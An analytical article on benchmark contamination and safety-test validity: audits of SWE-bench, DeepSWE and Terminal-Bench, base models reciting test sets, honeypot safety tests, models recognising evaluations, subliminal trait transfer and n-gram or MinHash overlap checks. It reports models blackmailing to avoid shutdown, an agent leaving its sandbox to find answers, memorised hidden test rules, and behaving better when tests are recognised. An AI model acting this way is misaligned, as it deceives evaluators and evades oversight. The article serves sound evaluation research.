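Companies rarely publish the data used to train a released agent, so outsiders can't retrain it without the suspect material and compare the results. They have to infer from the agent's behaviour whether it was trained on a benchmark. Audits of coding and terminal agents have found good evidence that some models have memorised parts of public benchmarks. The audits have also found many faulty tests, which distort scores even for a model that has memorised nothing.

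### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software-repair tasks, and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further improvement.

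OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests for the Python tool Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. For example, the original change behind a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one of them.

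The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, which are more likely than the rest to be faulty. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, and the other tasks were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, leaving little room for real progress beyond the leading score of 80.9%.

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included, from memory, that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This undermines the test, which should measure whether an agent can work out the fix from the older code, even though a programmer could find the same information in Django's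 release notes and use it in real work.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to draw details of the task out of the other model. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the worst cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

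The published examples vary in strength. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task, yet it described the bug and gave the exact change to a search pattern. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy. The question also included the purpose of the fix. GPT-5.2's example is also weak, because the hint described the bug (a needless database query when the username is missing) and most of the two-line fix follows from that. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so we can't use the probe to work out how many points memory added.

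Faulty tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the description, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while a model that is better at programming but doesn't remember the fix will probably fail. OpenAI reports evidence that, for this reason, models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed.

### SWE-bench Pro

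OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and 731 of them are public. The same probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of broken tasks; it had found no new contamination.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then had two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). In one broken task, the instructions specify a line that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks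 are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the same count, tests that accept incomplete work are the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 3.6% of the benchmark where the fault should have made passing harder. The engineers' figures put this minimum at 5%. Models may have guessed the missing requirements in those tasks or remembered the original change, but the audit did not investigate which.

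### DeepSWE and answers looked up during a test

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro take their tasks from the recorded history of software projects, so a solution existed before the test did. Datacurve wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch to avoid this. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), a member of the company, asks whether an agent can complete a substantial change when it has no published solution to retrieve. In one task, the agent must extend the small programming language ABS so that a program can take every second or third element of a list. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its overall rankings.

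The design also makes it harder for an agent to look up answers during the test. A software repository normally contains its history, and if that includes the later fix, an agent can print it with a single command. An agent with web access can also search for the original discussion. Chivers reports in the news outlet Semafor that Kimi K3 left its test environment during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online. DeepSWE's solutions were never added to the projects' histories, and Epoch AI notes that the agents work in sealed containers without internet access.

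An agent's score rises equally whether it looks up an answer during the test or remembers it from training. Sealing the environment is meant to stop lookups, but remembered answers have to be addressed by removing test items from the training data. An auditor can usually tell from the trajectory whether the agent looked up the answer, because a lookup leaves a tool call and its result. OpenAI's conversational probe of SWE-bench Verified tested only what the models remembered.

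DeepSWE's protection against contamination weakens with time. According to Harbor's *DeepSWE* page, Datacurve distributes the benchmark through Harbor, a public platform, so developers may train later models on it or on imitations of it.

### MaxxBench

A model that has memorised a solution should do worse when the task changes slightly. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies this idea to 89 DeepSWE tasks. It changes the requirements or the starting code and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Small changes, such as requiring lowercase filenames, sharply reduced the scores of many agents, according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which repeated the comparison with two models. Both ran in the same harness, with four attempts at each original task and two at each modified one:

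| Success rate | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| On the original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| On the modified tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Drops of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Each drop has a standard error of about four points if all the attempts are independent, and six or seven if attempts at the same task always succeed or fail together. The 2.5-point difference between the two drops is smaller than either standard error, so it doesn't show that Kimi depends more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek does.

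The modified tasks may simply be harder, because an extra requirement adds another way to fail and altered starting code may conflict with the rest of the project. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests that the models may have overfitted, but it does not measure how much the changes would lower the performance of a model that had never encountered DeepSWE. An Inflation Score would require that measurement.

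Comparing many models on both versions helps less than one might expect, because harder tasks don't lower every score equally. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of six models on the old and new versions of a coding benchmark:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
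| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

SWE-2's fall from third place to last may reflect a harder benchmark rather than overfitting. In the new version, reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, the grading is stricter, and the tasks cover more kinds of work. A model that can just manage the older tasks may fail many of the larger ones even if it has seen neither set before.

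The failed attempts would be better evidence of whether an agent remembers the original solution or finds the modified task harder. If an agent reads a requirement for lowercase filenames but still uses unusual filenames from the original DeepSWE solution, it probably remembers that solution. If it names the files correctly but makes an ordinary programming error, the task's difficulty is the more likely cause. Testing models whose training ended before Datacurve released DeepSWE would also give an estimate of how much harder the modified tasks are than the originals.

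### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. Ten days later, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published a technical report with evidence that the model had learned rules found in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests. An agent taking Terminal-Bench is given the instructions but not the tests used to grade its work. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro cited requirements that appear only in the tests as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

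*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the search for hidden rules on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two settings, with one attempt per task. In the first, the model worked on the task normally, and a judge model looked for rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in earlier tool results. That excludes rules the agent had looked up. In the second, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. These are the numbers of tasks with at least one apparent hidden rule:

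| Setting | Tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 63 | 9 (14.3%) | 1 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 66 | 34 (51.5%) | 6 (9.1%) |

The 14.3% is a share of tasks and the original 23.3% is a share of attempts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Only ten tasks account for the difference during normal work, though a gap this wide would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap in the second setting.

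Some of the rules could be guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When asked for its instructions, K3.1 Pro listed the exact upper and lower limits that the hidden test checks for all four voices. But music textbooks print standard ranges for these voices, and a capable model may fill in such details, so the match on all eight limits is suggestive but not conclusive.

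A second example, from a task on measuring radioactivity in food, is harder to explain as guessing. While working normally, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation, for which it had a physical reason, but rejected it on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the resulting answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. A guess would more naturally have followed the model's own view of the physics. The edited task file in the original report is even stronger evidence against guessing, because a model that is only guessing has no reason to prefer its guess to a written instruction.

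The judge may also have made mistakes, such as missing a rule that the instructions imply in different words, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives no error rate for it. Kimi K3 provides a rough check, since the same judge read its attempts at the same tasks. K3 dates from July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 came out in August, so K3 can't have trained on the finished version. It probably hadn't seen version 3.0 either, which also dates from July. K3's rates of 1.6% and 9.1% are therefore a reasonable estimate of how often guessing and judging errors produce an apparent hidden rule. K3.1 Pro is more capable and may guess better, but it would have to guess far better to account for the whole difference.

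Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, its initial training ended before Terminal-Bench 4.0 existed, and it was most likely exposed to the rules during post-training. Moonshot does not appear to have responded publicly to the findings.

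It is unknown how much recall of hidden rules raised K3.1 Pro's score. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives Moonshot's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, a lead of 7.5 points. Artificial Analysis measured 67% for K3.1 Pro, so the high score doesn't depend on Moonshot's test set-up. K3.1 Pro cited an apparent hidden rule in 14.3% of tasks, so recall could account for the whole lead, or for almost none of it if the model would have passed those tasks anyway. Rerunning the benchmark with the hidden rules changed and the new ones stated in the instructions would give a better estimate.

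### Base models that recite test sets

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested four base models, which have had little or no post-training. People usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a new question. The researchers did this for 20 benchmarks but let the model keep writing after it had answered. A base model naturally continues with more questions in the same style. If it writes another question from the test set, with the correct answer, it has probably trained on that item, because the prompt doesn't contain it.

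To count as a match, the complete question, all the answer options and the reference answer must agree with the original, apart from capital letters and spacing. The base version of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash still reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's programming questions with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example". In one run on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it answered the question it was given and then wrote out 15 more in the order of the test file, 14 of them without an error.

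A match isn't always evidence of exposure. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that has seen one can write the other. All four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, including two that recited little else. A model with no matches may still have been exposed, because it may have learned a test item without being able to repeat all of it.

To estimate how much a score depends on recited items, the researchers define the Anti-Hack score, which marks every recited item as wrong:

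Anti-Hack score = (1/N) Σ sᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of test items, sᵢ is the model's score on item i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the model recited that item and 0 if not. These are the averages over the 20 benchmarks, with a looser version in which reciting the question alone is enough:

| Base model | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Anti-Hack, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |
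| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last under either rule. But the Anti-Hack score is a penalty and shouldn't be read as an estimate of ability, because it assumes that the model would have failed every item it recited. One can also compare ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not recite. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of those items gives the last column below, with all figures in per cent:

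| Benchmark | Items recited | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 87 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 |

On OpenBookQA and GSM8K, ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it hadn't recited, which suggests that it could have answered many of the recited ones without having seen them. HumanEval has only six questions that it didn't recite, too few to support any conclusion. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it answered about 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the others, so memorization may have added several points to its score. But ERNIE may have trained on the whole test file and recited only the parts it had memorized best, in which case its accuracy on the other items is inflated too. The recited questions may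 also have been easier.

The score also depends on the matching rule. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval, with more tests and sometimes different reference code. ERNIE's score falls from 100 to 3.7 on HumanEval but only from 84.8 to 78.7 on HumanEval+, because it recites the questions but not the newer reference code. If reciting the question alone counts as a match, the HumanEval+ score falls to 1.2.

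The recitations are nevertheless the clearest evidence of contamination in any of these audits, since a model couldn't reproduce a test file in order, spelling mistakes included, by guessing. They are much weaker evidence that contamination is accelerating, the trend in the paper's title. Four base models at one point in time can't establish a trend, and the comparison over time for agents covers only Kimi K3 and its successor.

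### Routes into the training data

None of these audits shows whether the contamination came through synthetic data. Ordinary copies of public repositories would be enough to explain what OpenAI found on the software benchmarks. ERNIE's recitations look more like direct copying, because they keep the questions' misspellings and order. A model rewriting the questions would probably have corrected the spelling, and there would have been no reason to keep the order. But a search for exact recitation would miss most reworded items, so it can't rule out that ERNIE trained on those too.

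Synthetic data is most plausible in the case of K3.1 Pro, because the exposure seems to have happened in post-training. Reinforcement learning directly on the benchmark's tasks could teach a model to satisfy the hidden tests, since only attempts that did so would earn a reward. It would less easily explain why the model memorised the rules as instructions. A better explanation for that would be that a person or a model rewrote the tasks for training and moved the hidden requirements into the instructions, which is a natural way to repair an incomplete task description. This is speculation, and the audits contain no evidence for it.

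Looked-up answers could enter training data through a teacher model. If the teacher finds a fix in a repository's history, its attempt passes the tests, and a filter that checks only for success will keep the trajectory. The student then trains on a copy of the reference solution, even though its developer regards the data as synthetic. Checking whether this happened to a released model would require the trajectories and a record of where each task came from.

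## Training data that resembles tests of safe behaviour

Developers also test whether an agent is honest, refuses harmful requests and respects limits. A common test is the honeypot, an invented situation that gives the model an easy way to do something wrong. For example, an AI agent working for an airline might read in an email that another system will replace it unless its refund figures improve, and it has permission to edit those figures. The test measures how often the agent falsifies them.

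Developers often have language models write such scenarios, both for testing and for training. A training scenario might threaten a hotel agent with replacement and give it access to the guests' ratings. It shares no text with the airline test but presents the same temptation. A shortcut is also easier to learn here than in coding, where each task needs its own solution, because the right response to nearly every honeypot is to leave the bait alone. An agent that learns to recognise these scenarios could get a perfect score without being any more honest elsewhere.

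### Training close to the test and far from it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has compared the two kinds of training data directly. In 2025 it reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several synthetic datasets to reduce this behaviour. They measured how often the model took the harmful option in three honeypot tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model finished its initial training before the scenarios were published, so it can't have learned them from the web.

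Most of the datasets consisted of honeypots with a structure similar to the tests. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice in a chat. These are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model resists and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
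| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the explanations, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to act openly and within the rules, while it wrote its responses. They removed these instructions before training.

Training on the advice data matched the best result from training on honeypots, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on honeypots lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on similar honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not reduce misalignment on the held-out assessment. This resembles shallow generalization in tests of skill.

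Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails in the tests, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison because the models differ in many other ways.

The low rate of harmful behaviour after training on the advice data seems to come more from the quality of the responses than from the type of scenario. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, slightly worse than with the basic honeypots. The difference between the advice scenarios and the test still matters for interpreting the score, because a model that wasn't trained on honeypots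 can't have passed by learning what they look like.

Other distant data also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to chat-based safety training made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures, a case of distribution drift, largely to the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools and so did not prepare them to act as agents.

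All of these results come from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers may get different results, and that these tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they didn't include.

### Whether synthetic scenarios teach a model to recognise a test

A model may also pass a honeypot because it recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. If r is the share of test scenarios it recognises, m₁ its rate of misconduct in those and m₀ its rate in the others, then

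measured rate = r · m₁ + (1 − r) · m₀

The rate in real use is closer to m₀. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If recognition caused this difference, an increase in r from 10% to 60% would lower the measured rate from 37.5% to 30% without any change in how the model behaves in real use. But the cause is uncertain, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also have the most obvious dangers. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

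The best evidence that synthetic scenarios could raise r comes from Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version remarked, without prompting, that it was in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* links this behaviour to safety training that had been expanded to cover conduct broadly similar to that in some of the tests. When the institute asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. The training may therefore have made the model think of testing more often without making it better at identifying tests.

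Anthropic also compared activity inside an early post-training version of the model with activity inside the final one, using honeypots very similar to those in the training data. Of the features it tracked (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts), the one for fake or suspicious content had grown the most. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, misconduct increased in some settings. But even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Recognition of tests therefore explains part of its improvement on some of the tests, but not all of it.

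None of this isolates the effect of the honeypots, because Anthropic reports no version of Sonnet 4.5 trained without them. The closest comparison is Opus 4.5, whose training included no honeypot-like scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that an early version remarked less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but the rates were similar by the end of training. So a model can develop this habit without being trained on honeypots.

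The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* goes beyond the evidence when it uses this result to argue that recognition of tests emerges by itself rather than by accident from badly designed training environments. Anthropic hypothesises that Opus 4.5 acquired the habit partly from training to think about the motives behind users' requests, which would have led it to consider testing as one possible motive. If so, synthetic data could still be responsible, even though it doesn't resemble the tests.

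Longer training alone may increase how often a model's outputs mention being tested. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, discuss two 32-billion-parameter models with the same training data, one of which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Its outputs mentioned being tested about twice as often as the other model's. Bharadwaj and Kirk add that this may not apply to frontier models, which developers train quite differently.

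Researchers can use synthetic text to teach a model to associate a cue with testing. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on invented documents that link type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, with evaluations. They could then treat type hints in a model's code as a sign that it took the situation for a test. Those documents were made to teach the association, whereas honeypots in safety training are meant to teach good conduct. To find out whether honeypots also teach models to recognise tests, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with honeypots and one with an equal amount of data unlike the tests, and compare how well each copy distinguishes new tests from records of real use.

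Whatever the cause, newer models mention tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Experiments on those effects have had mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which mentioning a test had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

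Counting such remarks also misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. In the same paper, all six open-weight models almost never mentioned being tested, but a simple measurement of their internal activity could partly separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish the full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5, the other model trained on synthetic honeypots, because the model had so often recognised the tests and had probably done so silently in other cases.

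### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Checking that training data doesn't resemble a safety test still leaves the model that wrote the data. A teacher can pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats.
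2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. A filter removes any output that refers explicitly to the trait.
4. A student model trains on the remaining sequences.
5. Asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers with the teacher's enthusiasm for cats.

The filter fails because it checks for words about cats, while the preference affects which numbers the teacher generates. A person reading the data would see nothing wrong either.

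Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between independently initialised models. Their mathematical argument helps to explain why, and a simplified version is short. Let the student start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher have the same weights plus a small change Δ that contains the preference. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

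δ = η JᵀJΔ, so that δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The second expression is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer rules out a step away from the teacher's change.

Later work shows that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the two models had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of students that named the favoured animal with a higher probability than any control, and the median increase among those students, in percentage points:

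| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the smallest shares are well above chance. But the medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller than the medians. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as ordinary post-training data does.

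Researchers disagree about what carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as it was in the teacher's output. In Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo models only 5–36% did. A developer therefore can't count on rewording or shuffling to remove a trait. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while training all of a model's weights, which contradicts the claim that it is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

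These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences in small models, and the Pythia models have only 160 million parameters. Training the students longer could strengthen the preference but made them worse at predicting ordinary text. It is uncertain how readily a tendency to deceive would spread when training a large agent.

The risk is relevant to current practice, though. Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when the teacher supplied its probabilities for every token of the student's own text, and the distillation stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super works similarly. Developers also commonly use one of their own models to write training data for another, so the two may share a base model. Anthropic chose Sonnet 4 to write the difficult-advice data partly because Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct. Subliminal learning is another reason to check a teacher's conduct as well as the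 text it writes.

### What a sound test of safe behaviour needs

The test scenarios should have a different origin from the training data. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it built no close copies of its alignment tests for training. When audits or monitoring reveal a problem, the company builds a small fixed test that reproduces it and tries remedies against that test. It takes the training data for the remedy from a third source and does not use the original audits and monitoring in the process. This protects against direct overlap, but if the same family of models writes all three sets of scenarios, the sets may still share settings, phrasing and plots. Using outside authors would reduce that risk.

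Records of real use provide a more independent check. *ATBench* (2026) describes a small model trained on 2,000 synthetic trajectories to judge whether agents had behaved safely. Training improved its judgements on trajectories from the same generator and on R-Judge, a test made from real agent interactions. The gain on R-Judge can't come only from learning the generator's patterns. The model was tested only as a judge, but developers could test an agent's own conduct in the same way. Real records also show how realistic a test is. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) runs test scenarios and real deployment tasks through the same harness, then asks the model to tell them apart.

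Evidence from deployment can reveal failures that no one thought to test for. The most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared while Anthropic's staff were using the model for complex work, not in the company's tests. Tests of ordinary size can also miss rare failures. If an agent behaves safely in all of 1,000 independent test scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is about 3/n for n scenarios without a failure). An agent that faced similar situations 100,000 times a day could then fail up to 300 times a day. This limit applies only to situations like those in the test.

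Readers of a safety score also need to know how closely the training data resembles the test. The Sonnet 4.5 system card reports that the scenarios in one of its datasets are very similar to some used in training. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has an appendix on how early alignment tests influenced training. But Anthropic redacted parts of the Mythos Preview report, including some of its discussion of overlap with tests. For benchmark contamination in general, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google do in the system cards it reviewed. A useful disclosure for a safety test would name the models that wrote the training and test scenarios, and state how often the developer changed the training after seeing the results and how often the model remarked on being tested.

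## Methods for detecting overlap and overfitting

A developer's statement that its training data doesn't overlap with a test is only as reliable as the search behind it. The developer can search the data directly, while an outsider usually has only the finished model. Either can flag material that isn't a copy of the test (a false positive) or miss a copy (a false negative).

### Matching runs of words

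The usual search of training data is an n-gram check:

1. Convert all the text to lower case and remove the punctuation.
2. Store every run of n consecutive words in each test item. A common choice is n = 13.
3. Slide a window of n words over each training example, one word at a time.
4. Flag the example if any window matches a stored run.

The check is cheap because it reads each text only once. Suppose the customer in an invented airline test writes: "I want to use two $100 vouchers on booking H3T9, which covers me and my son, but your website only lets me enter one of them." The request has 26 words and therefore 14 runs of 13. These are the results for three training examples that copy it:

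| Training example | Longest shared run | 13-word runs shared |
|---|---|---|
| The same request with booking number K7Q2 | 16 words | 4 of 14 |
| The same request with booking number K7Q2, and "app" for "website" | 9 words | 0 |
| "My son and I are on booking H3T9. I have two $100 vouchers and the site accepts only one. Can you apply both?" | 3 words | 0 |

Changing two well-placed words defeats the check. A search for a shared run of 50 characters also misses this example, because the longest identical stretch is 43 characters. With n = 8, the check would catch the second example but not the third. With n = 3, it would catch all three but also flag a large share of ordinary airline conversations.

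Some developers set a threshold on the share of matching runs instead of flagging every single match. If G is the set of 13-word runs in a text, the share is

η = (number of runs in G that also occur in the other collection) / |G|

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) required texts that a model had certainly not trained on, so it included only those with η below 20%. MIMIR, an earlier collection, allowed up to 80%. The first example in the table shares 29% of its runs with the test item, so it would count as a copy under the 20% rule and as new text under the 80% rule.

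A share threshold reduces false positives from stock phrases and quoted policies, but the share depends on which text supplies the runs in G. If a 2,000-word trajectory contains the whole request verbatim, the share is 100% when G holds the request's 14 runs but only 0.7% when G holds the trajectory's runs.

### Near-duplicate hashing

Near-duplicate hashing looks for texts that have many short runs in common, even if they share no long one. It uses the Jaccard similarity of two texts, where A and B are their sets of, say, five-word runs:

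J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two-word change in the example leaves 12 of the request's 22 five-word runs intact, so J = 12/32, or about 0.38. The fully reworded request shares none of them, so J = 0.

Calculating J for every pair would be slow, since a million training examples and 3,000 test items make three billion pairs. MinHash avoids most of this work. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals J. The program repeats this with, for example, 100 hash functions in 20 groups of five, and compares two texts in full only if they agree on every number in at least one group. The chance of that is

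P = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

The probability that hashing flags a pair is over 99.9% at J = 0.8, 47% at J = 0.5, and only 14% for the request with two changed words. Hashing is good at removing near-identical documents but unreliable for edited test items. It also fails when a short item sits inside a long trajectory, because the union in the formula includes every run of words in the trajectory, which makes J small. For agent data, the developer should extract the customer's request and compare it separately.

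### Embedding search and judge models

Embedding search can find a reworded item even when it shares no phrases with the original. It flags pairs of embeddings a and b whose cosine similarity, (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖), exceeds a threshold, or keeps the examples nearest to each test item. This takes more compute than matching words because the embedding model has to process the whole dataset.

Embedding search mostly errs by matching tasks that are related but not equivalent, as with more than half of the sampled close matches to MBPP items in Olmo 3's data. A threshold strict enough to exclude these would also exclude many real duplicates, so embedding search is more useful for finding possible duplicates than for deciding which ones are real.

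A judge model can make that decision by applying a written definition of a duplicate to both texts. It can detect that splitting a booking solves both tasks, which the other methods can't do directly. It is also the most expensive method per pair, and its counts depend heavily on the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that a small, openly released model that scores whether two items are semantic duplicates would reduce the cost. They have fine-tuned early versions on their judge's labels.

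### Why rare overlap produces false alarms

Let π be the share of training examples that are duplicates, s the share of duplicates a check catches, and f the share of other examples it wrongly flags. The share of flagged examples that really are duplicates is

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)
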